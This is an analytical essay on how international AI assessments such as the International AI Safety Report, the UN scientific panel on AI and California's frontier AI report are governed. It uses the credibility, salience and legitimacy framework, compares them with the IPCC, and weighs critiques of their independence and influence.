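The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, writers and wording. The panel must meet at least twice for each report to comment on drafts. The secretariat collates those comments, coordinates the edits and advises the chair on making the text suitable for policymakers. If panel members can't agree, the chair decides, and those who still object can only ask for a recorded dissent like Ireland's.

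These procedures formally covered only the interim version and the first full edition. The British government was supposed to review them before any further report, but by July 2025 the official page for Bengio's panel showed changes only to the list of members. The second edition seems to have followed much the same process. Planning ran from February to July 2025, and the decision to focus on emerging risks followed what Bengio called extensive consultation. Bengio and colleagues state that the writers "jointly had full discretion" over the content, under the chair's leadership.

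The report's closest equivalent to Nebraska's mediators is its secretariat. For the second edition, the secretariat had nine staff from Britain's AI Security Institute and five from Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded. Britain had commissioned the report and Bengio chaired it, so other governments had to rely on mediators who did not answer to them. An elected committee in Nairobi, for example, cannot recommend replacing any of the staff.

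Politicians became involved again at the launch. Ministers could not change the findings, but they could use forewords to tell readers what the findings were for. PR Newswire carried the announcement on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. The edition opens with Bengio's foreword, followed by forewords from a British and an Indian minister. The British minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that a shared understanding of AI would build trust and enable adoption.

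### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The UK government said its principles for the Safety Report drew on best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, but it did not adopt the IPCC's best-known practice, in which governments approve the summary of each major report line by line.

| Decision | International AI Safety Report | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to produce a report | Governments at the Bletchley summit | Member governments |
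| What to cover | The chair, within the summit's mandate | Member governments approve the outline |
| Who writes it | The chair | Co-chairs and their staff, from nominations |
| Who has the last word on the summary | The chair | Member governments, by consensus |
| What happens to dissent | A footnote or appendix, under the 2024 rules | Governments can ask for a record of differing views |

The IPCC's 195 members have not always kept assessment separate from policy advice. When the IPCC began in 1988, its job included making recommendations and identifying possible elements of a climate treaty. In 1990 the UN set up a separate committee to negotiate the treaty, and the IPCC stopped formulating policy options. After that, it was supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

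*Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel* (Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell, 2025) describes how governments approve an IPCC summary. The scientists who led the assessment also chair the approval session, which is planned for five days, and the summary's drafters help them answer governments' objections. Delegates may question whether a sentence is clear, whether it expresses the right level of certainty, or whether it tells them what to do. Because approval requires consensus, the drafters have to accommodate every objection that a government holds strongly.

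About 120 governments attend such meetings, but only around 40 are active. They include Brazil, China, India and Saudi Arabia, so active participation isn't limited to rich countries. But when a session runs over, delegates who depend on the IPCC's travel fund may have to leave before it ends. Interest groups have also tried to influence the process. In 1995 observers saw an American industry lobby, the Global Climate Coalition, working with Saudi and Kuwaiti delegates in what looked like an attempt to slow the meeting. The IPCC later restricted lobby groups' right to intervene.

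Governments that have negotiated every sentence of a report can't easily disown it, and their officials learn a lot while preparing. The Paris climate agreement also requires governments to take stock of their progress every five years, and IPCC reports are a formal input. The Safety Report has no comparable place in any treaty. If governments had spent a week arguing over its summary in January 2025, they would probably have found it harder to leave the report out of their statement at the Paris AI summit a few weeks later. But the summary might have been much vaguer, and it might not have been ready in time.

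Pouget and colleagues note that an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, and that critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to get political agreement. They recommend an IPCC-like process for the UN and a faster one, led by scientists, for advanced AI. Some of the people Hughes and colleagues consulted preferred a compromise, in which governments would approve the outline and comment on drafts but authors would make the final decisions. The Safety Report's panel members can comment but have no vote on the outline.

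Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, makes a related distinction between gathering evidence and forming a consensus. Bommasani, who helped write the Safety Report's second edition, thinks the report is the best synthesis of evidence for AI policy but does not think it should also try to create agreement among scientists. Giving the chair the final say suits a synthesis, but it would be a strange way to establish what a whole field believes, let alone what 30 governments believe.

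### Whether the Safety Report really makes no recommendations

Bengio's group has kept its promise in a narrow sense. The second edition describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. The group doesn't say which mistake is worse, as it would have to in order to recommend a policy.

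But the group had to decide which measures to describe, and at what length. The second edition has 52 pages on risks and 50 on managing them. The pages on managing risks cover companies' risk management, technical safeguards, models that anyone can download, and ways to make society more resilient. The report has no section on legal liability or on slowing down AI development. An official who uses it as a guide to the available options will get a list that the group has already narrowed, even if it described each option fairly.

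In the cancer disputes that Jasanoff studied, officials could claim authority over a decision by calling it risk management. Bengio's group treats much of risk management as a scientific subject, with some justification, since researchers can test whether a filter stops a model from helping someone make a weapon. But how much inconvenience to legitimate biologists that protection is worth is a value judgment that tests can't settle.

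Some of the people closest to the report seem to read it as practical advice. In his foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that it "highlights practical approaches", including "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises certain precautions if its model reaches a certain level of capability. Bengio went further in a statement quoted in AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, calling it essential to provide "clear pathways for appropriate and effective risk management". Offering a pathway is not quite a recommendation, but it usually implies that someone should take it. The update itself, part of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* series, covered only safeguards and risk management.

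The rule is still useful because it lets governments with opposing policies nominate experts without committing themselves to anything. The UN scientific panel has adopted it too, according to Mila, to avoid becoming politicised. The rule did not stop the United States from withdrawing its support in 2026. One drawback is that officials who accept the findings have to work out for themselves what to do about them.

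### Embeddedness and the Canadian cod

Bengio's group gives governments little control over its text. Other assessments are more embedded, meaning that the organisation that will use them carries out the work itself or controls it.

Cash and colleagues found that managers in North Atlantic fisheries tended to trust scientists who worked closely with them. But when fishermen thought the managers were playing politics, they often distrusted the scientists as well. Inshore fishermen in Newfoundland and Nova Scotia made this complaint about the committee that advised Canada's fisheries department in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Before the northern cod collapsed, estimates of the stock included offshore boats' catches but not inshore fishermen's observations that they were catching fewer fish. The department later opened up the process, and early interviews suggested that the reforms had made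 its assessments more credible and legitimate.

So an embedded assessment should influence its sponsor more and everyone else less. Two American reports on AI offer a rough test of at least the first half of that claim.

### The National Security Commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in its annual defence bill in 2018 and asked it for recommendations. The commission was independent by law, but the officials who would read its recommendations chose its members. The leaders of six congressional committees chose twelve of the fifteen, and the secretaries of defence and commerce chose the rest. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it.

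The commission sent Congress recommendations throughout 2020, before finishing its final report, and Congress put several of them into the next defence bill, which became law on 1 January 2021. One section set up a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to computing power and data. The commission had proposed such a resource in spring 2020. The final report, more than 700 pages long, appeared two months after the law and included draft wording for further legislation.

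This is good evidence of influence, though not of originality. Fei-Fei Li and John Etchemendy at Stanford University had been campaigning for a similar research cloud, and members of Congress had introduced their own bill to create the task force. Congress was also much more willing to plan than to fund. The final report recommended raising spending on non-defence AI research to $32 billion a year by 2026. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators was still urging Congress to reach that figure.

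The commission's independence was also open to doubt because its members included the head of Amazon's cloud business and the chief executive of Oracle, whose companies wanted to sell computing services to the military. The commission held its meetings in private until a federal judge ruled in 2020 that it had to follow the law on open meetings. Neither issue seems to have bothered Congress much, but a campaigner worried about military AI would have had good reason to find the commission less legitimate than its sponsors did.

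### The California report and SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned a report when he needed to resolve a political problem. On 29 September 2024 he vetoed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophic harm. The same day, he announced that Fei-Fei Li and other experts would help the state develop better rules. Li had publicly opposed the bill, so its supporters had some reason to suspect that Newsom had chosen advisers who agreed with him.

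Li led the working group with Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft in March 2025, invited comments, and released *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June. They declined to support or oppose any bill, but they argued for making companies disclose their safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, reporting serious incidents, and giving legal protection to outside researchers who test models. Their recommendations were much closer to instructions than anything in the Safety Report.

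Wiener had already introduced a new bill, SB 53. Its early version included whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster. On 9 July, three weeks after the final report, he added requirements for large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto. The law allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

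The law names the working group, credits it with "sound principles", and repeats almost word for word its statement that "targeted interventions" should balance the technology's benefits against its risks. The wording is distinctive, the report came before the amendments, and the earlier version of the bill shows what changed. No other AI assessment has such a clear link to a binding law.

California might have passed such a law without the report. The earlier bill, SB 1047, had already included safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. The US Senate had also removed a proposed ban on state AI laws from a federal bill on 1 July, eight days before Wiener's amendments. The report's main effect may have been to show which parts of SB 1047 Newsom could accept. Legislators still did not adopt everything in the report, dropping a plan for independent audits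 and giving outside researchers no legal protection.

The Safety Report may have had a small part in this. The working group cited it, and the California report's lead writers, Bommasani and Scott Singer, also helped write the Safety Report's second edition. It is hard to say how much of the evidence would have reached California's policymakers without it, since the same researchers knew most of the underlying studies anyway.

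Both American reports are famous partly because legislators used them, so we can't judge from them how often embedded assessments succeed. The Global Partnership on AI's own member governments mostly ignored its experts' recommendations, so being close to governments and making recommendations were apparently not enough. Congress had a defence bill to pass every year, and Newsom had vetoed one AI bill and was likely to receive another. Their advisers knew which decision was coming and who would make it. Bengio's group was writing for 30 governments at once and usually could not know this.

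## Thresholds and trade-offs among the three attributes

An assessment written for 30 governments has at least 30 audiences. One official needs a usable answer before a meeting, while another mainly wants to know whether anyone from her country had a say. The Global Environmental Assessment project concluded that an assessment seemed to need enough salience, credibility and legitimacy to have influence. "Enough" implies that each audience has a minimum for each attribute, and that a report below any of those minimums won't influence that audience.

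### The threshold rule

For a single audience, strength in one attribute can partly make up for weakness in another. A ministry may put up with a badly timed report from people it trusts completely. But the report must still reach the ministry's minimum on all three attributes. A report with several audiences has to meet each audience's minimums.

Suppose an audience gives a report scores of s, c and l for salience, credibility and legitimacy, and the lowest scores it will accept are S, C and L. Then the rule is:

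- if s ≥ S, c ≥ C and l ≥ L, the report's potential influence on that audience is s + c + l
- otherwise, its potential influence on that audience is zero

The influence is only potential because an audience can still ignore a report it finds relevant, sound and fair. A plain sum is the simplest way to let one attribute compensate for another, but a real ministry might care twice as much about credibility as about the other attributes.

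Adding up the scores without checking the conditions can mislead, as the table shows with invented numbers. Scores run from 0 to 10, and every audience requires at least 4 on each attribute.

| Audience | Report A: salience, credibility, legitimacy | A's total | Report B: salience, credibility, legitimacy | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety institute | 9, 9, 7 | 25 | 5, 6, 7 | 18 |
| Industry ministry | 6, 8, 6 | 20 | 6, 6, 7 | 19 |
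| Government that had no part in report A | 5, 7, 2 | 14 | 6, 5, 8 | 19 |
| Sum of scores | | 59 | | 56 |
| Potential influence under the threshold rule | | 45 | | 56 |

Report A has the higher sum, but the government that had no part in it gives it only 2 for legitimacy. That government's other scores therefore don't count, so Report A loses all 14 points the government gave it, while Report B keeps its 56.

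If better science raised A's credibility with the excluded government from 7 to a perfect 10, A's potential influence there would still be zero. Bringing in reviewers from that country might instead raise A's legitimacy there from 2 to 4, but delay the report and so lower its salience to the safety institute from 9 to 7. The scores would still add up to 59, but under the threshold rule A's potential influence would rise from 45 to 59.

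Which report is better depends on its purpose. A is more useful for changing how safety institutes test models, and its writers might reasonably give up on the third audience. But A's excellent scores with the safety institute don't help much if the aim is an agreement that all three audiences must sign. The Safety Report, which most countries had no part in, is probably more like A, though real scores would be very hard to measure.

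### Trade-offs between pairs of attributes

Assessors can rarely improve one of the three attributes without affecting the others. In *Balancing credibility, relevance and legitimacy*, Sarkki, Niemelä and colleagues (2013) asked people who had worked on biodiversity assessments about the trade-offs they had faced. ("Relevance" is their word for salience.) They ran two workshops in 2011, each with 11 scientists and policymakers, and interviewed eight people, seven of them scientists. The workshop participants described assessments that had or hadn't influenced anyone, then linked the reasons to the three attributes. This is a good way to find out what experienced people worry about, but it can't show that the attributes explain influence, because the researchers had supplied them as categories.

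Many of the stories were about salience and credibility. One policymaker said that officials could not wait three years for peer-reviewed papers. But haste can damage credibility, as participants saw when the IPCC's 2007 report included an unjustified projection that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035. Opponents used the mistake to attack the IPCC's whole review process.

Clarity can also reduce credibility. Before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, policymakers wanted figures in euros from a study of the economics of biodiversity, but its scientists sometimes struggled to find the science to support such figures. A scientist who worked on another assessment, *Global Biodiversity Outlook 3*, complained that its summary left out the uncertainties in its extinction scenarios, which the scientists had considered among their main findings. The summary's clear tipping points made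 the problem more concrete for delegates, though.

But policymakers don't always want simple answers. One told Sarkki and colleagues that it was "completely wrong" to think they couldn't deal with ambiguity. If scientists present a result as the absolute truth, officials can only obey it or ignore it, and they often ignore it. Bengio's group, by contrast, left a lot of uncertainty when it forecast that progress could be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. That forecast was safe for the group's credibility but of little use to an official.

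Making an assessment more salient can reduce its legitimacy if it serves one group of officials so closely that others suspect it of serving vested interests. Workshop participants warned that some negotiating forums ignore such work. Sarkki and colleagues also cite a study of a tool for managing water supplies, in which close links with policy made the tool highly relevant but left some users unhappy with its science and its fairness. Including everyone can make an assessment more legitimate but less salient, because it takes time. If all the participants have a veto, one determined interest group can delay a report until after the decision has been made.

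Legitimacy and credibility can conflict over who takes part in an assessment and how many views it includes. The IPCC's emissions scenarios covered a wide range of conflicting views, which was fair to the people who held them but produced many complicated storylines. Researchers cited by Sarkki and colleagues thought that fewer, simpler scenarios would have been more credible and relevant but would have excluded less typical views. Line-by-line approval by governments involves a similar trade-off.

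Assessments also take up the time of people who have other jobs. Universities reward scientists for papers rather than assessments. In Britain's National Ecosystem Assessment, a two-year project, one interviewee said that volunteers were worn out after 13 months. Officials have trouble getting permission to travel to long scientific meetings, and they change posts so often that their ministries lose what they learned. An assessment that needs famous scientists for credibility and senior officials for salience depends on the people with the least time to spare.

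### Changes that raise two attributes at once

Some changes improve both salience and legitimacy. The clearest example is a formal request from governments, which lets them choose questions they care about and makes it harder for them to dismiss the result as someone else's project. *Global Biodiversity Outlook 3* had no such mandate. One interviewee said governments could ignore it because "they did not ask for it" and had no influence over its content. But a mandate usually brings tighter political control, and scientists working informally are freer to study subjects that governments would rather avoid.

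Wider review can raise both credibility and legitimacy. Sarkki and colleagues found that exploring many points of view often complemented checking quality and explaining uncertainty. In an AI assessment, a reviewer who speaks Yoruba could find model failures that a team working in English would miss, and Nigerian officials would have more reason to think that somebody had considered their country. Wider review usually takes longer, however, which may reduce salience.

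Assessors can also spread a trade-off over several years. The scientists who had to produce figures in euros for Copenhagen gained attention and standing, which let them be more cautious in later work. This is risky because politicians may commit themselves to the early numbers and resent any correction.

### How thresholds move as an issue matures

Sarkki and colleagues suggest that policymakers tolerate uncertainty better while they are still defining a problem, and want more definite advice once they have to implement a policy. The researchers don't treat this as a law. The biodiversity economists needed clear numbers at the beginning because they were trying to win an audience for a new idea. But in both cases the minimum an audience would accept changed over time.

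The minimum an audience will accept can also rise after a mistake. Sarkki and colleagues thought that assessors in a situation like the one after the glacier error should concentrate on quality control and independence, even if another audience still wanted faster answers. They expected legitimacy to matter most where the facts are uncertain and people also disagree about values.

If AI follows the same pattern, a report could lose influence without getting worse. In late 2023, many governments mainly wanted to know what the new models could do, and few had laws to defend. By 2026 there were binding rules, and anyone who could lose money because of a rule has a reason to ask who chose the evidence for it. An expert panel that seemed representative enough in 2024 may not seem so in 2027. This is a guess based on biodiversity and climate policy, but it is one reason to expect a UN panel to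 become more useful over time.

### The UN scientific panel's design

The diplomats who set up the UN scientific panel had to make these trade-offs for 193 countries. They mostly agreed that the panel should be independent of technology companies, but disagreed more about its independence from governments. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that the bloc of developing countries wanted a light link through which governments could guide the panel's administration and governance, and more say for governments in nominating experts. The Global North "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence.

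Oweke negotiated for the developing countries, so this is one side's account, but both positions make sense. The government of a country with few AI researchers may not find it reassuring that independent scientists will run everything, because most of those scientists will come from elsewhere. A government whose researchers already dominate the field has less to lose by leaving them alone. It may also sincerely fear that other governments would bargain over the findings, as they do at the IPCC.

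Governments got a vote on the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI but no formal say in its text. According to IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI*, António Guterres put forward the names on 4 February 2026, and the General Assembly appointed all 40 people for three years from 12 February. They come from 37 countries, and eight are from Africa, whereas the Safety Report's second edition had no writers from African institutions. The two groups may differ less in where their members work, since Hoda Heidari, whom the UN lists under Iran, and Adji Bousso Dieng, listed under Senegal, both teach at American universities.

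Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, so Dieng's seat gives Senegal's government no more right to comment on a draft than Ghana's government has, even though Ghana has no national on the panel. Kenya has a nominee on the Safety Report's Expert Advisory Panel but nobody on the UN panel. The UN panel has wider membership, but governments that take part in the Safety Report have a more direct way to object.

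Governments left many of the UN panel's working rules open because they could not agree on them. At the IPCC, member states decide the rules on conflicts of interest and on how to prepare and approve reports. The UN panel's two co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write these rules themselves, for 40 people who mostly meet online. According to Oweke, governments also wanted to protect the panel from UN agencies competing for money and mandates, and were unwilling to give its secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Yet Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) say in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* that the secretariat is now in that office.

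The panel has to publish every year, much faster than the IPCC, and can issue thematic briefs in between. The briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. That is a sensible compromise between speed and credibility if readers know which kind of document they have. But a minister who quotes a brief in a speech will probably attribute the finding to the UN panel without mentioning that it came from a brief.

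### The preliminary report and its critics

The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The 40 experts took three months to complete it, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). They covered seven domains in fewer than 60 pages, including references. In the chapter on those domains, economic implications get about one page, and science, health, education and agriculture share two. A labour or health minister would find the relevant subject in the table of contents but little detail about it in the text.

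The breadth did let the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI address concerns that the Safety Report had mostly left to others. The panel reported that the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15%. It wrote that most countries, including many rich ones, lacked the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also gave examples of AI's benefits, such as a system that has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. For a government worried about missing out on AI, this information is more salient than further coverage of biological weapons.

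A week after publication, Tucker and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argued that the panel had not shown its independence. The panel had named its donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, which the critics described as a private fund rooted in technology wealth. It had not published the amounts, any conditions on the money, or the members' individual interests. Tucker and colleagues stressed that this was not evidence of capture, but they found it awkward that three rich countries and such a fund were paying for a panel that warned about the concentration of power in rich countries and companies.

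This criticism seems right, and the panel could answer much of it with little effort. The European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps these declarations confidential but has a committee review them. Four of the UN panel's members have their main jobs at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, so readers would want to know at least which parts of the report they worked on.

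Tucker and colleagues also accused the panel of smoothing over disagreement. Its mandate was to document both consensus and disagreements among scientists, but the members declared a "broad consensus" and added that nobody had to endorse every point. Forty people from many fields must have had arguments, and the statement doesn't show what they were about or who lost. Three months was not long to settle them, but describing a disagreement is often quicker than resolving it.

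Two of the other criticisms are weaker. Tucker and colleagues thought the panel had emphasised catastrophic risk and given much less attention to existing harms and inequalities. The page counts make this doubtful. The sections on unequal access, information, human rights, culture and children take up about 12 pages, while those on AI agents and on security and the environment take up about four. But the panel's publicity emphasised that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities, so someone who read only the press release might well agree with the critics.

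They also objected that the panel criticises companies for testing their own products but then relies on evidence from companies and groups close to them. One of their examples is the estimate of how quickly AI is learning to do longer tasks, the best known of which is METR's. The panel can hardly avoid such evidence, but it could explain how much it trusts each source.

The critics disclosed some connections of their own. Virginia Dignum had sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and the website that published the article had received money from the Omidyar Network. Neither connection gives them an obvious reason to be hostile.

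Their proposed remedies included a published method for reaching conclusions, records of deliberations, a conflict-of-interest committee, pooled funding and a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat. Most of these would probably make the panel more credible and legitimate. But records and formal responses to comments would take time that 40 part-time experts may not have, so the panel would do well to start with declarations of interests.

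The panel does not appear to have replied publicly. Some of its members, though, discussed scientific disagreement at an event in New York in September, according to New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026). Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know about AI's risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, where experts still disagree. If the next report makes that distinction clear, it will answer part of the complaint. Joëlle Barral, another member, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Barral may be right, but she is an executive at Google DeepMind, so a sceptical listener could reasonably want a declaration of interests before deciding how much weight to give the remark.

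### Geneva and Bridgetown

Delegates at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, had less than a week to read the preliminary report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says it put the executive summary online in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026), an article from the Chinese state news agency, called the report an important reference for the discussions. Speakers asked for fairer access to AI, international cooperation and practical measures instead of abstract ethics. Many governments had wanted these things for years, so it is hard to see what the report changed.

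The same two reporters described a presentation by Song Haitao, a panel member who runs an AI research institute in Shanghai. Song said that developing countries lacked the capacity to evaluate and audit AI systems, which is one of the panel's findings, and that China was helping them through the UN. This example shows why independence from governments requires more than a rule that members serve in a personal capacity, although Song may only have been stating a fact, and a state news agency has its own reasons for choosing that part of a talk.

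The Dialogue brought in a larger audience. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Even if he exaggerated slightly, the UN panel can reach governments that were never at Bletchley or Seoul. Their presence in Geneva is stronger evidence of the UN's legitimacy than of the report's influence.

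In November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The day before, the panel released a brief on building countries' AI capacity. In his opening remarks, Guterres said the brief highlighted the value of countries testing AI in their own languages, because models work far worse, and can be less safe, in languages ranging from African ones to Caribbean creoles. The topic suited Barbados, whose prime minister, Mia Mottley, complained that small states often have no say in the rules that affect them.

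The summit ended with a Call to Action that urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted countries to develop a common framework for managing AI risks within a year. The panel's brief covers the same topics as the Call to Action, but this overlap alone does not show that the brief influenced it.

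The panel probably fitted its brief to the existing agenda, which is good for salience but makes influence difficult to detect. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), published two days before the brief, already mentions a roundtable on access, inclusion and linguistic diversity and the proposal for a risk framework. By then, 32 countries and the European Commission had also signed a Norwegian and Finnish call for control of the most advanced models. Praise for a UN panel from the head of the UN at a UN summit is only weak evidence that anyone else has taken up the panel's work.

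### The proposal for two reports

Pouget and colleagues had recommended a different arrangement in August 2024, after a workshop in July. They thought no single institution could satisfy everyone. Including many countries slows an assessment down, covering many subjects makes it less coherent, and relying on peer-reviewed research leaves out the newest data from companies. So they proposed two reports. The UN would produce a broad one over several years, with governments deeply involved. Outside the UN, independent scientists would write a narrow annual report on advanced AI.

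Publishing more than one report suits the threshold rule. No single report has to reach every audience's minimum on every attribute, as long as each important audience accepts at least one report. A safety institute could use a fast technical report, and a government that distrusted that report could use one it had helped to negotiate.

Finding a host for the technical report was harder, and Britain ended up keeping the role. Pouget and colleagues compared three alternatives on competence, independence, resilience to political disputes and global inclusiveness. The OECD was strong on competence but mixed on the rest. The International Science Council, a non-governmental body, was strong on independence and inclusiveness but had less secure funding. The network of AI safety institutes scored well only on resilience to disputes.

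| | UN report proposed in 2024 | Actual UN panel | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Many risks and benefits | Opportunities, risks and impacts in seven domains | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI |
| Pace | A cycle of several years | Annual reports, with briefs between them | About one edition a year, with Key Updates |
| Governments' part in the text | Deep involvement, on the IPCC model | No formal say | Nominees comment, and the chair decides |

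Governments adopted only half of the plan. The UN panel has the broad scope that Pouget and colleagues wanted, but not the negotiations that were supposed to make governments accept the findings. Pouget and colleagues had warned that a purely scientific process at the UN might dilute the material on risk and still lack the legitimacy of an intergovernmental one. Independent scientists now write two annual reports, and governments don't approve the text of either. The UN's report is more inclusive and the Safety Report is more detailed, so they still complement each other, but they are more alike than they would have been under the original plan.

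They also have Bengio in common. Pouget and colleagues favoured some overlap in experts and staff, which lets the UN use the Safety Report's technical depth. The results are visible in the preliminary report, which cites the Safety Report's First Key Update and borrows the phrase "evidence dilemma". Bengio can also keep the two groups from duplicating each other's work without the many meetings that would otherwise be needed.

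But Pouget and colleagues also warned against "excessive entanglement", and a shared chair looks like a case of it. Having two reports helps because an audience can reject one and still accept the other. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a government has a 20% chance of rejecting each report. If the two judgements are independent, it rejects both only 4% of the time. If it judges both by what it thinks of Bengio, it could reject both 20% of the time, and the second report would not reduce the risk that it accepts neither.

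The real risk is somewhere between those figures. Bengio has final say over the Safety Report, but he is one of 40 members of the UN panel and co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a journalist whose main concerns are different. No government seems to have cited his role in both as a reason for ignoring either report.

Still, the arrangement makes agreement between the reports less informative, and gives anyone who thinks Bengio is too pessimistic a reason to dismiss both. It also takes a great deal of one person's time. The UN could get most of the benefit by sharing several experts and having a different person lead each report. Pouget and colleagues point to the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of the economics of climate change, which the UN drew on widely without any formal link.

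## Where the framework explains too little

One explanation for the outcome of the Paris summit is that the Safety Report had lost its salience. This explanation is circular if the only evidence for it is that the participants left the report out of their statement, because it then infers the cause from the effect. The summit's programme and the ministers' comments on publication day provide some other evidence, since they already showed where governments' interest had gone.

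In other cases the framework is too easily adjusted to fit the outcome. If a strong-looking report fails, a researcher can say that its users must have had private doubts, or that nobody ever called the three attributes sufficient. If a weak-looking report succeeds, the researcher can say that its users must have thought better of it than outsiders did. Any of these explanations may be true, but they are hard to check because the attributes are people's judgements, and almost nobody recorded those judgements about the AI assessments at the time.

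### Judging the attributes after the event

A recent Austrian example shows how this happens even to careful people. FORWIT, a council set up in 2023, advises Austria's federal government on research and innovation. In *Quality Management in Science Advice*, Buntfuß and König (2026), both on the council's staff, looked back at two of its projects. One had taken part in both projects and recalled what happened, while the other asked questions and took notes. They then sorted the recollections by credibility, relevance and legitimacy. They acknowledge that the impact of scientific advice is hard to assess, so they looked instead at whether the advice had the quality the council itself thought it needed.

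One of the projects was a set of recommendations for whichever government took office after the 2024 election. The council drafted the text first. Its staff felt the document lacked credibility, so they then found supporting literature and added a long set of endnotes. An outsider who judged credibility by counting references would have rated it highly. The staff knew how the endnotes had been added, but they also remembered the recommendations as having had no visible effect on policy, which may have influenced their judgment.

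Buntfuß and König also cite Heink and colleagues, who in 2015 criticised the framework as too abstract and vague for use in evaluation. An evaluator has to decide whose judgement counts, how much of each attribute is enough, and which attribute a given complaint belongs to. Ireland's objection to the "excessively negative" tone of the Safety Report's interim version is mostly about legitimacy, since it concerns what the writers chose to consider. But an evaluator could reasonably classify it under credibility, as a charge of bias, or under salience, because Ireland's representative worried that policymakers would stop listening. If two evaluators classify the same objection differently, their scores don't mean much.

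Researchers who test the framework can also end up testing something else. Hansson and Polk (2018) studied five projects in which researchers worked with outside partners, and found the three concepts inadequate for evaluating impact. Belcher, Ramirez and colleagues replied in *A response to Hansson and Polk (2018)* that the study had mostly asked participants how they felt about working together. In places, "credibility" meant mutual respect between colleagues. The framework is about what users think of the knowledge they receive, and participants can work well together but still produce a report that nobody outside the project believes.

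Belcher and colleagues wanted researchers to measure outcomes more objectively. That advice applies equally to the framework's supporters. If a researcher asks an official in one interview whether a report was credible and whether it was useful, the answers will probably match.

### What water officials said they wanted

The most direct criticism of the framework is in Dunn and Laing (2017), *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, which drew on more than seventy interviews with policymakers in urban water. Dunn and Laing found that the three attributes poorly predicted what the policymakers cared about. The policymakers gave credibility and legitimacy much lower priority than relevance, and Dunn and Laing argued that the framework mainly reflects scientists' perspective.

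Dunn and Laing proposed four other criteria: applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility. Research meets them if officials can use it, it covers enough of the problem, it arrives when officials need it, and they can obtain and understand it. Dunn and Laing acknowledge that this list effectively counts relevance twice.

The interviews are weaker evidence against the framework than they first appear, because people rarely mention a requirement that is always met. A car buyer may talk about price and boot size without mentioning brakes, but wouldn't buy a car without them. Similarly, water officials who get most of their research from engineers they already trust may require credibility without mentioning it. The threshold rule allows for this, since people won't worry about an attribute that is safely above their minimum.

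But this defence limits what credibility can explain. If nearly every report that reaches an official is credible enough, credibility can't explain why some reports influence the official and others don't. It would matter only in the rare case of a report that fell below the minimum. That seems about right for the AI assessments, since there is no sign that governments ignored the Global Partnership on AI's experts because they didn't believe them.

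Urban water also raises fewer doubts about legitimacy than AI does. A city's water officials mostly share a government and a water system, so they have less reason to ask whether foreigners chose the evidence to hold their country back. Some governments do ask this about AI. Low interest in legitimacy among water officials is therefore weak evidence of how much diplomats in Geneva care about it.

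Tangney (2017) replied in the same journal with *What use is CRELE?*. His argument was partly about words, as he thought Dunn and Laing had fallen into ambiguities that often confuse users of the framework and had left other ambiguities in it unaddressed. He also argued that evidence of the kind they had collected should not by itself decide whether a framework is worth using. He saw dangers in adopting their four criteria, and concluded that the older framework, though flawed, at least points to appropriate priorities for using evidence in public decisions.

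A lobbyist's briefing could be applicable, comprehensive, timely and easy to read, and still be wrong or unfair. Officials who judged evidence only by those four criteria would have no reason to reject it. Designers of AI assessments should therefore probably side with Tangney.

His reply is much less useful for explaining what happened, because whether officials should care about fairness is a separate question from whether they did care when they used or ignored a report. Dunn and Laing could be wrong about what makes good policymaking and still describe policymakers accurately.

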